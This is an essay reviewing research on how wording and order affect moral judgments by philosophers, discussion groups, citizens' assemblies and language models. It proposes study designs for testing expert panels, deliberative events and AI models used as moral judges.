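Many philosophers reply to experiments on laypeople with the expertise defence, arguing that trained philosophers judge such cases better and that lay errors are therefore irrelevant, just as ordinary people's poor intuitions about infinity are no reason to distrust mathematicians. The experiments on philosophers count strongly against a simple version of this defence, in which training prevents wording and order from affecting a person's immediate reactions.

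Horvath also doubts that philosophers receive the right training for such immunity. Chess players see thousands of positions and soon learn whether a move was good, but philosophers who judge a trolley case get no comparable answer. Before the recent experiments, philosophers also seldom discussed whether order or wording had affected them. A 2008 study found order effects even in chess, among masters though not among grandmasters. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, replies that philosophers do receive sufficient feedback on their intuitions. The most obvious source of feedback is objections from colleagues, but colleagues who have read the same description may share the reaction it produces.

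In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini separates two claims the defence can make. Philosophers might have better intuitions than other people, or they might only use their intuitions better, by discarding the doubtful ones. An experiment that records initial reactions tests only the first claim. Rini adds that famous cases make poor test material, because a philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years faces a different mental task from someone reading it for the first time.

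In Kauppinen's account of the better use of intuitions, philosophers consider a case to test a particular hypothesis, alongside other cases and with their reputation at stake. They check the verdict against principles, publish it and face critics who look for mistakes. They can also decline to rely on a verdict. Jeff McMahan, for example, argued that a pedestrian may kill a careful driver in self-defence if the driver would otherwise kill her in a freak accident, but warned that intuitions about the case were too weak to test a theory. By contrast, someone filling in an anonymous questionnaire has no hypothesis to test and may just want to finish.

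This is a good objection to treating the experiments as a test of moral philosophy, because a quick survey answer does not represent work that takes months of writing, criticism and revision. The objection is less effective as a defence of expert judgment in general, since experts might also fail a more suitable test. Kauppinen's account also raises a problem, as Rini pointed out to him, because a philosopher with a theory in mind is best placed to see what a case is for but also most likely to be biased by the theory. Commitment to a theory could make a verdict very steady without making it any better.

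It is also uncertain whether arguments do much to change verdicts. Horvath argues that philosophers already support their verdicts on cases with reasons instead of relying on intuition. But he also describes a 2017 study by Wysocki in which reading an argument for or against a verdict had no significant effect on what participants concluded. The case was about knowledge, not morality, so the result is only suggestive, but it is a reason to test whether written argument makes moral verdicts steadier before assuming that it does.

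### What a fair test of slow expert judgment would need

Kauppinen doubts that anyone can use cases to test expertise without evaluating the experts' judgments themselves. That may be true of testing whether experts are right, but a researcher can still test whether wording changes their verdicts.

The cases would have to be new, so nobody could repeat a published opinion. Each expert would receive one wording at random and keep it throughout. They would have several weeks to read, write a reasoned opinion, answer written criticism and revise. Their critics should have read the same wording, as in a same-frame group.

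The researcher would need three comparison groups. One would be experts who answer at once, to show how much the slow process adds. The other two would be educated people without training in ethics, with one group answering at once and the other going through the same slow process. Without these two groups, the researcher could not tell whether an improvement came from expertise or merely from time and criticism.

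Participants should also be able to say that a verdict is too uncertain to rely on. If experts discard their uncertain judgments and the remaining ones are steady, that would support the claim that experts make better use of intuitions. Non-experts need the same option, because dropping uncertain answers might make anyone's judgments steadier. Kauppinen cites research from 2010 in which ordinary people's more confident judgments about cases varied less. The researcher should report how many verdicts each group withheld, since a group that withholds nearly all of them provides little guidance, even if the rest are steady.

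The test would also need control variants and an estimate of how much experts' answers vary when the question stays the same, which the researcher could get by asking some of them again after a few months.

Recruitment would be the hardest part. If experts' quick answers showed the 47-point gap found in 2015, and the slow process halved it, a study would need about 120 experts per cell, or 480 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study included only 104 professors specialising in ethics. If each expert judged four unrelated cases, with the wording assigned separately for each, as few as 120 experts might be enough. None of the studies in Horvath's review used a design close to this one.

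### Passing lay answers to experts

Consultations commonly survey the public and then ask a panel of experts to review the result. The 2015 figures show how this could go wrong. With the "saved" wording, 57% of the other academics and 68% of the philosophers preferred the safe programme. With the "die" wording, 83% of the other academics and 79% of the philosophers preferred the gamble. If the other academics were the public and the philosophers were the expert panel, the panel would confirm the public's choice both times, and its agreement would look like independent support even though both groups had responded to the same wording.

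A panel that sees the result of only one wording also cannot correct it. How respondents give their answers can matter as much as the wording. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found that laypeople's judgments about medical ethics can reverse depending on the task and how the researcher presents the treatments. Experts therefore need the exact questions, the answer options and the results for each version, not just a summary of what the public thinks.

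Experts can also introduce their own wording. *Biases in bioethics* notes that specialists have used terms such as "diabetics" and "hypochondriacs" even as they became more aware of the moral difference between "epileptics" and "persons with epilepsy". A panel that rewrites the public's answers in professional language may add a frame that was not in the survey.

Experts are still worth including because they can check facts, spot a missing option or explain why two descriptions that look equivalent are not, though none of the experiments tested how well they do these things. The experiments do show that organisers can't assume expert review removes the effect of wording. Organisers can measure that effect by randomly assigning experts to different wordings and collecting their verdicts before they confer. A panel of 20 could detect only a very large difference between wordings, but such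 a difference would be worth knowing about before anyone presented the panel's verdict as a correction of public opinion.

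## Testing group discussion and citizens' assemblies

Someone who reflects alone, even an expert, has only the description she was given. Talking to other people can introduce a different description if some of them have read one. The political scientist James Druckman tested how much this matters in *Political Preference Formation* (2004).

Druckman gave 580 participants four problems, including the disease problem, and described the outcomes as gains or losses. Participants answered in one of four conditions. In the control condition, they read one description and answered alone. In the second, they saw both descriptions. In the other two, they discussed the problems in groups whose members had either all read the same description or read different ones.

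In the control condition, participants who read about losses were more likely to make the choices associated with the loss frame than participants who read about gains. Showing people both descriptions largely removed this difference. Discussion reduced it more in mixed-frame groups than in same-frame groups. Druckman also found that expertise made participants less susceptible to framing, unlike the philosophical training that Schwitzgebel and Cushman examined.

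The result for people who saw both descriptions is awkward for advocates of discussion, because adding a sentence to a question takes far less time and money than holding a meeting. If people who read both descriptions and answer alone show as small a gap as people who have discussed the problem, the meeting may still have value, but it adds no protection against wording effects beyond what reading both descriptions provides.

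### Emphasis frames, and how long they last

In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Thomas Nelson ran a similar comparison with emphasis frames. Their 261 participants read about a proposal to reform campaign finance in the United States. One article stressed the threat to free speech, and another stressed the influence of special interests. Some participants then discussed the proposal with people who had read the same article, some did so in mixed groups, and others did not discuss it.

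The articles influenced participants who did not discuss the proposal. That influence persisted after discussion in same-frame groups but disappeared after discussion in mixed-frame groups. Mixed-frame discussion therefore did what a good refinement should do by the standard for emphasis frames, since opinions converged once people had heard both considerations.

Druckman and Nelson questioned participants again about ten days later, and by then the effect of the articles had disappeared even without mixed discussion. If a researcher measures raw opinion straight after people read a description, and refined opinion two weeks later after a series of meetings, the gap between people who read different descriptions may shrink simply because they have forgotten them. The group giving raw opinions should therefore answer after the same delay. Fading is less reassuring if people vote on the day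 they read the briefing, as assembly members often do.

### Same-frame groups give conflicting results

The two experiments had similar results for mixed-frame groups, but same-frame groups reduced the framing effect somewhat in one and left it unchanged in the other. Ilan Yaniv's *Group diversity and decision quality* (2011) reports that discussion in same-frame groups amplified the effect. Participants first chose alone between a risky and a risk-free option, then considered the same choice or a related one in a group. Preferences in same-frame groups moved further in the direction of the frame, while in mixed-frame groups they converged and the effect fell to zero.

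Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009), in *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, found almost no change. They recruited 34 groups of three from student clubs, laboratories and offices in and around New York, so the members already knew each other. The groups read that a West Nile virus outbreak was expected to infect 600 students at Columbia University, and had to choose between a research programme that would certainly protect 200 students and one with a one-third chance of protecting all 600. In half of the groups, the members had already made this choice privately. The other half first saw the problem as a group. Each group had to reach a consensus.

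| Who chose | Chose the gamble, "protected" wording | Chose the gamble, "infected" wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Groups whose members had already chosen alone | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Groups new to the problem | 60% | 83% | 23 points |
| All groups | 56% | 82% | 26 points |

The framing effect was significant for individuals but not for groups. However, when Milch and colleagues compared individuals with groups directly, they found no significant reduction, so the results don't establish that discussion removed the effect. With only 34 groups, the margin of error on the groups' gap is about 30 points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from no gap to one nearly twice as large as the individuals'.

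Their review of earlier work describes the same disagreement. Neale and colleagues (1986) used scenarios that included a version of the disease problem, and found a smaller framing effect after groups discussed the same wording their members had seen alone. Paese and colleagues (1993) used their own version of the problem and found a larger effect after such discussion, at least with the gain wording. The effect shrank when they gave groups the opposite wording.

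Later, larger experiments suggest that discussion among people who saw the same framing offers little protection on average. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on biases in foreign policy decisions, including the tendency to take risks to avoid losses. Groups were as susceptible as individuals.

| Experiment | Task | Was it moral? | Same-frame discussion | Exposure to the other frame in discussion |
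|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neale and colleagues | Several scenarios, including the disease problem | In part | Reduced the effect | Not part of the design |
| Paese and colleagues | Four scenarios, including the disease problem | In part | Increased it in the disease problem, at least for gains | Reduced it |
| Druckman and Nelson | Campaign finance reform | Mostly political | Left it unchanged | Removed it |
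| Druckman (2004) | Four problems, including the disease problem | In part | Reduced it less than mixed-frame discussion did | Reduced it more |
| Milch and colleagues | Protecting students from a virus | Yes, since other people's health was at stake | About the same as for individuals | Not part of the design |
| Yaniv | A risky option against a safe one | Studied as decision quality, not morality | Amplified it | Reduced it to zero |

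The tasks in the table count as moral only on the broad definition that McDonald and colleagues use, which includes any choice with other people's lives or welfare at stake. None of these experiments asked groups whether an act was right or wrong. It is uncertain how far the results apply to such judgments, because people might well defend a verdict on the hospital case more stubbornly than a preference between two vaccine programmes.

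### What could reconcile these results

Part of the disagreement may come from how groups turn opinions into a decision. Suppose groups of three vote on the disease problem without saying a word to each other, and the majority wins. If 72% of individuals choose the sure programme under one wording and 22% under the other, about 81% of groups will choose it under the first wording and 12% under the second. The gap grows from 50 points to nearly 70 although nobody has changed their mind. For a share p of individuals, the share of three-person groups with a majority is

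3p² − 2p³

which pushes any share above one half upwards and any share below one half downwards. By the same formula, silent voting in the virus experiment would have produced a gap of about 40 points. The observed gap of 26 points hints that discussion had some moderating influence, though with so few groups this could be chance. An experiment that records a single group decision will therefore tend to find more amplification than one that asks members for their private opinions afterwards.

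Discussion also changes which arguments people hear. Milch and colleagues recorded the discussions and asked each group to write down its reasons. Twelve groups mentioned certainty in their written reasons, for example by noting that at least 200 students were guaranteed protection, and three of them chose the gamble. Of the 22 groups that did not mention certainty, 20 chose the gamble. Eight of the 18 groups given the "protected" wording mentioned certainty, compared with four of the 16 given the "infected" wording.

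This fits a simple account of amplification. A description makes one argument easier to think of, several members think of it independently, and each takes the others' agreement as support. That agreement is weak evidence because the members' errors have a common source. In a mixed-frame group, someone is likely to have thought of the other argument. The written reasons alone can't establish this account, since groups wrote them after choosing and may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons. But what members said during the discussion showed a similar pattern. Groups that spoke more in favour of the certain option chose the gamble less often.

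Some same-frame groups may also work out the other description for themselves. Milch and colleagues point out that it is easy to show that "200 of 600 saved" means "400 die", so one member who notices it can convince the rest. If one person in five would notice, larger groups would have an advantage, because the chance of including such a person is about 49% in a group of three and 83% in a group of eight. The virus experiment gave some sign of groups translating between descriptions. Individuals wrote about helping or saving twice as often with the "protected" wording as with the "infected" wording, while groups did so about equally often with both. But people who notice that two descriptions match must still decide which programme they prefer, and groups with the "infected" wording still wrote more about illness and death and leaned towards the gamble in their choices.

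People may also defend an answer they have already given. The virus problem gave little support to this idea, because groups whose members had decided beforehand did not differ significantly from groups whose members had not. In a second task in the same experiment, people said either how much more money would make them wait three months for a cash prize, or how much less they would accept to receive it today. The wording had no significant effect on individuals' answers. Groups new to the problem were much more patient when the question was about waiting, but groups whose members had already decided showed no such effect. This result comes from only 15 new groups, and the choice was not a moral one, but it is a further reason to survey only half of an assembly's members before they meet.

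**Convergence in mixed-frame groups.** The joint decision of a mixed-frame group can't be attributed to either wording, so researchers have to compare the answers of members who read about gains with those of members who read about losses. If everyone in the group ends up agreeing, the gap between these answers is zero by definition, whether the members weighed both descriptions carefully or all deferred to the most confident person.

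A researcher can tell these apart by varying how many members of each group read each description. Suppose six of eight members read "80% survive" in some groups and two of eight do in others. If the groups with six approve of overriding the patient's refusal much more often, members are converging on whichever description most of them read. The framing effect then appears as a difference between groups, so comparing members within each group would miss it.

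### One briefing for everybody

Members of citizens' assemblies and similar events are chosen to differ in age, income and politics, but they usually all receive the same briefing, hear the same speakers and vote on the same question. For wording effects, an assembly may therefore work as one large same-frame group rather than a mixed-frame group.

Majority voting makes this more serious in a large body, because a 20-point framing gap among individuals can almost completely determine the group's recommendation. Suppose an assembly of 99 people is drawn at random from a public in which 60% would approve of a proposal under one wording and 40% under the other. If deliberation didn't change each member's sensitivity to wording, the assembly would approve the proposal with a probability of about 98% under the first wording and 2% under the second.

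Organisers try to prevent framing effects. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, then spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups with trained moderators. Participants receive briefing materials with the main arguments for and against each proposal, question a balanced panel of experts or policymakers, and answer the questionnaire again. Balanced materials protect well against emphasis frames, since everyone reads the arguments on both sides. They protect less well against equivalency frames, because a briefing can include all those arguments and still give every medical figure as a survival rate rather than a death rate.

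### The New Haven experiment

*Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised experiment within a Deliberative Poll. In March 2002, 133 people from the New Haven area of Connecticut spent a weekend discussing whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses. The organisers randomly assigned them to 16 small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday everyone returned to both issues. Participants answered the same questions before the event, after the Saturday morning session and at the end.

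The figures below show how far opinion on revenue sharing moved away from local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, on an index from −1 to 1.

| Order of discussion | From first interview to Saturday midday | From Saturday midday to the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing first | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Airport first | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

People changed their minds about revenue sharing mainly while they were discussing it. They had all received the briefing materials in advance, so the discussions and expert sessions must have caused most of the change. Opinion on the airport changed less. Groups that had not yet discussed it changed about half as much as groups that had, but this difference could be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on its expansion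 in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

The totals matter most for a framing test. Both halves of the sample moved in the same direction overall, by fairly similar amounts, so the order of the issues probably did not determine the result. This is weak evidence that judgments were steady, because the experiment was not designed to detect an order effect at the end and had only eight groups per order. The two issues were also much less alike than pushing a person and turning the trolley in the trolley problem, which makes a strong order effect less likely. Neither issue is a standard moral question, although revenue sharing involves a dispute about fairness between richer and poorer towns.

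### When the order of votes decides the winner

The New Haven experiment is more informative about a different kind of order effect, which can arise even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose an assembly has to choose between local control, voluntary sharing and mandatory sharing, and its members are split equally into three camps.

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
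| One third | Local control | Voluntary sharing | Mandatory sharing |
| One third | Voluntary sharing | Mandatory sharing | Local control |
| One third | Mandatory sharing | Local control | Voluntary sharing |

Two thirds of the members prefer local control to voluntary sharing, two thirds prefer voluntary to mandatory sharing, and two thirds prefer mandatory sharing to local control. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins, so the chair can determine the outcome by setting the order of the votes.

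This cannot happen if members' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Voluntary sharing falls naturally between local control and mandatory sharing. The third camp's preferences are not single-peaked on this line, because it prefers both ends to the middle.

Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. On revenue sharing, this share rose from 52% to 80% over the weekend. Much of the rise again came while people were discussing the issue. In the first half of the weekend, the share grew by 21 percentage points in the groups discussing revenue sharing and by 7 in the groups discussing the airport. In the second half, after the groups switched topics, it grew by 21 points in the groups that had started with the airport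 and fell by 2 in the others. On the airport, where most rankings already fitted a line, the share rose only from 77% to 81%.

So discussion appears to have made the group's choice less dependent on the order of votes, at least on the unfamiliar issue. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the standard errors were small, although Farrar and colleagues did not run a formal test. A group that has discussed an issue may still be sensitive to wording. If a briefing leads everyone to place the options along the same line, their rankings will fit together better, but a different briefing might have suggested another line and another winner.

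### Issue guides, polarisation and domination

Public Agenda's *Beyond Debate* describes research on whether discussion groups have more civil and productive conversations when a guide sets out a range of approaches to a problem instead of two opposing sides. Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012), in *Framing for Democracy*, extended this work with students who had different amounts of practice in deliberation. Those with more practice were better than a control group at reframing an issue in a deliberative way.

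The second finding is encouraging, because a group that can redescribe an issue depends less on whoever wrote its guide. But this research is about the quality of the conversation, and a civil, interesting conversation could still lead to a verdict that depends on the guide. The two kinds of guide also aren't equivalent, because one with three or four approaches gives readers options that a two-sided debate leaves out. The experiments on ethicists showed that extra options can change opinions about the original ones.

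*Deliberative Distortions* uses data from 21 Deliberative Polls to examine three ways group discussion might make opinions worse. Members of a group might become more alike in their views (homogenisation), the group's average might move towards the nearer extreme (polarisation), or opinions might move towards those of socially advantaged members (domination). None of the three occurred routinely or strongly. The study attributes this partly to the design of the events, which had moderators, varied membership and balanced materials.

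This evidence suggests that discussion does not always exaggerate a group's starting position, although it did in Yaniv's same-frame groups. Deliberative Polls also don't require participants to reach a consensus, which removes one source of pressure to agree. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) distinguishes persuasion within small groups from polarisation, and presents a statistical method for measuring this persuasion in a large randomised deliberation.

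A study of polarisation can miss the effect of a shared briefing. Suppose a briefing pushes every group in an event five points towards approving a proposal. Groups that already leaned towards approval will appear to polarise, while groups that leaned against it will appear to become more moderate. If there are equal numbers of each, these movements cancel out and the study finds no polarisation on average. To detect the shift, researchers need to compare these groups with others given a different briefing.

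### How to build the test into an assembly

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites the New Haven experiment and a later one by Sandefur and colleagues (2022) as attempts to separate the parts of a Deliberative Poll. The same approach can test wording. Farrar and colleagues explain that organisers might hesitate to give some participants a different experience because only some can then have the best one, and fewer people are left from whom to estimate what the public would think after deliberating. Changing the order of two issues avoids this problem because everyone eventually discusses both.

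Organisers can similarly vary the wording of a briefing early in the event and show everyone both versions before the final vote. Suppose a health authority convenes 192 people at 24 tables of eight to discuss whether hospitals may override a patient's refusal of treatment.

| Stage | What differs between members | What the organisers record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | A random half answer the question in advance | Private opinions |
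| First table discussion | 8 tables read "80% survive", 8 read "20% die", and 8 have four readers of each | Private votes, then each table's decision |
| Session with all members | Nothing, as everyone sees both descriptions | Private votes |
| Final ballot | The order of the options | Private votes and the assembly's recommendation |
| Some weeks later | Nothing | Private opinions |

Comparing votes from the first two sets of tables shows how much wording matters after members discuss the issue with others who read the same description. The organisers have to collect these votes before the whole assembly meets, since members will then hear the other description from speakers or people at other tables. The mixed tables show whether readers of the two descriptions move closer together. Votes after the full session show how much of the remaining gap disappears once everyone has seen both descriptions.

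Members should vote privately before their table announces a decision, because they may go along with a consensus they don't share. Moderators, whether people or language models, need the same instructions at every table and should not supply the missing description themselves. Afterwards, coders who don't know which version a table read can check the recordings to see whether anyone mentioned the missing description. If the gap between versions is small among tables that worked it out and large among the rest, adding one line to the moderators' instructions might be enough to reduce the gap.

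The organisers also need a comparison group outside the assembly, drawn at random from the people who agreed to take part. A third of this group would read "80% survive", a third "20% die" and a third both statements. They would all answer after the same interval as the assembly members. At the end, both groups could also answer the control variant in which the patient is delirious, to check that discussion has not made members less responsive to relevant facts.

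One assembly of this size can detect only a very large effect of wording. Given the moderate similarity within groups assumed earlier, the margin of error on the gap between the two sets of same-frame tables is about 23 points either way. Organisers would still want to know about an effect that large before publishing a recommendation. With ten such assemblies the margin falls to about 7 points, so bodies that run them regularly would learn more by using the same design each time and pooling the results.

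Online groups are a cheaper way to increase the numbers. Handgraaf, Milch and colleagues (2012), in *Web-conferencing as a viable method for group decision research*, compared online and face-to-face groups in an experiment that varied the gain or loss wording of a risky decision, partly because it is difficult to bring enough groups into a laboratory. Although an hour-long video call differs from an assembly, a few hundred calls could show which descriptions are most likely to change groups' judgments, and the organisers could then test only those at the assembly's tables.

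Organisers should tell members from the start that tables will receive different versions of the briefing, and that everyone will see all of them before the final vote. Keeping this secret would risk members' trust for little benefit. If members who have read both descriptions still vote differently in private depending on which they read first, the organisers should publish that difference next to the recommendation. A remaining gap of 8 points might not change the outcome of a 70% to 30% vote to override refusals, but a 52% to 48% majority could result from more members happening to read one version first.

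## Testing moral judgments given by language models

A language model can answer a moral question in seconds, so organisers may want to use one alongside or instead of a survey or assembly. A model used as a judge gives the verdict itself. For example, a health authority might describe the hospital case and ask whether the hospital may override the patient's refusal. A model used as an adviser recommends an answer to someone else, such as a member of the hospital's ethics committee. A model used as a simulated respondent answers as a member of the public might, so that organisers can estimate the result of a survey without running it.

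A language model used as a judge or adviser should shift its answers with framing less than the public does, but one used to simulate survey respondents should shift them by the same amount as the public. If 62% of people would approve under the wording "80% survive" and 42% under "20% die", a model that predicts 52% for both wordings is consistent, but each prediction is off by 10 percentage points.

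Running a model 1,000 times also differs from surveying 1,000 people, because the same model's response to the wording affects every run. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reviewed 1,980 simulated discussions, each among five language-model agents, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents started with about a third of the diversity of opinion in human assemblies, and giving them different personas did not make them deliberate as people do. Such discussions probably have the same weaknesses as those among people who were all given the same framing.

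### How to run the test

Researchers first measure the noise floor, which is how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. They send the prompt several times, each time in a new session so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, answers to the same prompt hardly vary, but changing the wording can still change them. When Elkins and Chun repeated some of their tests at zero, the difference in answers between wordings did not shrink.

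Researchers then change one feature at a time. In the hospital case, they could replace "80% survive" with "20% die", restore the original, and then swap the two options. They also need to test the option labels. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

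If a prompt assigns the model a role, researchers should also test the model without one. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this with 43 models that answered political questions as voters, legislators or judges. Their conclusions were much the same without the role instructions. When they shuffled the answer options, only the smallest model was clearly inconsistent.

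The order of options seems to matter more when a model has to compare moral wrongs. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two violations was worse, and used the answers to rank seven moral principles. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking in 26 of 30 sets. A set counted as changed even if only two neighbouring principles swapped places, but in one set the ranking almost reversed. When they averaged over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have stable and very similar rankings. Averaging over both orders cancels a preference for the first option, but it also hides how strong that preference was, so researchers should report each order separately as well.

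*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) combined these checks by using three forms of each question, two orders and ten repetitions, which gives 60 answers per scenario. These answers show how one model responds to one dilemma. Support for a claim about dilemmas in general depends on the number of dilemmas tested, just as support for a claim about discussion depends on the number of groups.

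### Everyday dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva applied most of this procedure to their 2,939 everyday conflicts from Reddit. In 129,156 responses to the rewritten versions, four models found the narrator, the other person, both or neither at fault, or gave no verdict. The flip rates below compare each response with the model's usual verdict on the original text.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasive additions | Change in point of view |
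|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Surface edits probably changed a few verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat their effect as noise because 7.5% is below the average noise floor. That floor is too high for this comparison because it is based on three runs. If each dilemma has two plausible verdicts, the comparable floor is roughly 3% to 6%. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose comparable floor would be under 3%.

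The effect of point of view is well above the noise floor, however that floor is calculated. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and removing the forum's vocabulary while keeping the first person changed 21.3%. Both rewrites moved verdicts from blaming one person towards blaming both or neither. Some of these changes may be reasonable, but they would still be awkward for an adviser, because two colleagues could describe the same dispute, one as a participant and one as an observer, and receive different advice.

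Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often, and verdicts that only the other person was at fault changed least. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed neither of them. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all dilemmas, adding self-justification made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. A simple tendency to agree with the user would have made them less likely to do so.

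### Answer formats

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for the verdict. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first, and another moved the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions for the model. A final version gave the model the story with no instruction to judge it.

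On 100 unaltered dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten texts, verdicts from the structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. No format was safest for every model. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

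When the models weren't told to judge, 55% of their verdicts on the unaltered dilemmas changed. They often gave supportive advice without assigning blame, and the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of the 55% is probably classification error, because another model sorted the free-form advice into the five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of this advice chose the same verdict only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame.

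Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than anything else they varied, but the comparison is not quite fair. They tested format on a sample with equal numbers of dilemmas from each of the four blame verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other person, and those verdicts are the most stable. The format sample therefore contained a larger share of the cases that any change is likely to affect, and repeating the same prompt would probably have changed more verdicts in that sample too.

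An organisation that uses a model as a judge can address the effect of format by choosing one format before it sees any verdicts and using it for every case. It has less control over point of view when users describe the cases.

### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas from seven fields, including medicine, finance and the military. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. Models had to agree or disagree that he "should rob the store" and, separately, that he "should not rob the store". Two longer wordings also mentioned the daughter, as in "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". Each model answered each wording 30 times.

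In the table, disagreement with "should not" counts as support for the act.

| Wording | Four small open-weight models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should" do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| "Should not" do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it requires the act | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models were Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini. The US group contained three GPT-5 models, two Claude 4.5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, and Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning. The Chinese group contained DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-8B.

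The small models' support swung by as much as 76 points, but the wording that produced 100% support adds the goal of saving the daughter as well as changing the negation. Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the negation, which is 53 points for the small models, 9 for the US models and 16 in the opposite direction for the Chinese models. Swings on single dilemmas can be much larger than these averages. In the robbery case, the US models' measured support rose from 40% to 98%.

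The small models mostly rejected whichever statement they received. They disagreed with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77% of the time. The scoring counted disagreement with "should not" as support for robbery, so these figures do not show that small models favour robbery when told it is wrong.

Two people read 198 responses, including the models' explanations, and their coding confirmed that the scoring was misleading. Of 102 responses scored as supporting the act, 39 (38%) did not support it, and 25 of those argued against it. For example, a model could disagree with "he should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong. After adjusting for which responses they had sampled, Elkins and Chun estimated genuine support across all the models at 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the longer negative wording. The wording still appears to matter, but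 much less than the forced answers suggested. The sample of 198 responses is too small for a precise estimate.

A better format would ask the model for its reasons before its verdict, and would let it answer "it may", "it depends" or "I decline to judge". Researchers shouldn't remove these answers afterwards. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) followed refusals with a standard prompt asking the model to pick an option, which turned the refusals into verdicts. Using a second model to sort the responses can have the same effect. When Elkins and Chun tried this with GPT-4o-mini, it never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal.

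### Gains and losses

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, each with a gain and a loss wording. One version might give an 80% chance of success, and the other a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models could recommend for or against the action, or answer "uncertain".

The recommendation changed in 32.4% of comparisons, but it reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. In most of the changes, the loss wording moved the answer from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". Rates of change ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8%, Gemini 3 Flash at 23.4% and GPT-5 at 33.4%.

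In a follow-up with three of the models, Zhang and colleagues found that 34.2% of recommendations changed between conversational versions of the two wordings, compared with a noise floor of 7.1%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the changes to 6.7%, about the level of noise. Showing people both descriptions had a similar effect in Druckman's experiment. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities themselves reduced the changes only to 22.8%. A prompt about the hospital case should therefore state that 80% of patients survive and 20% die. Most of these scenarios concern a person's own risks rather than right and wrong, so the remedy still needs to be tested on moral questions.

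### Comparing models with people

Researchers have to give a model and the people it replaces the same variants to find out whether the model would be steadier. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, either gave advice or imitated a participant. They showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often preferred doing nothing to acting.

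A second study with 490 people found the same bias in the models, along with another that people did not share. According to Cheung and colleagues, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rephrasing the question could change the decision even when the physical act stayed the same. This is consistent with Elkins and Chun's test, in which the small models tended to reject both statements. Using one of these models instead of a survey on such questions would have added a wording effect that the public did not show.

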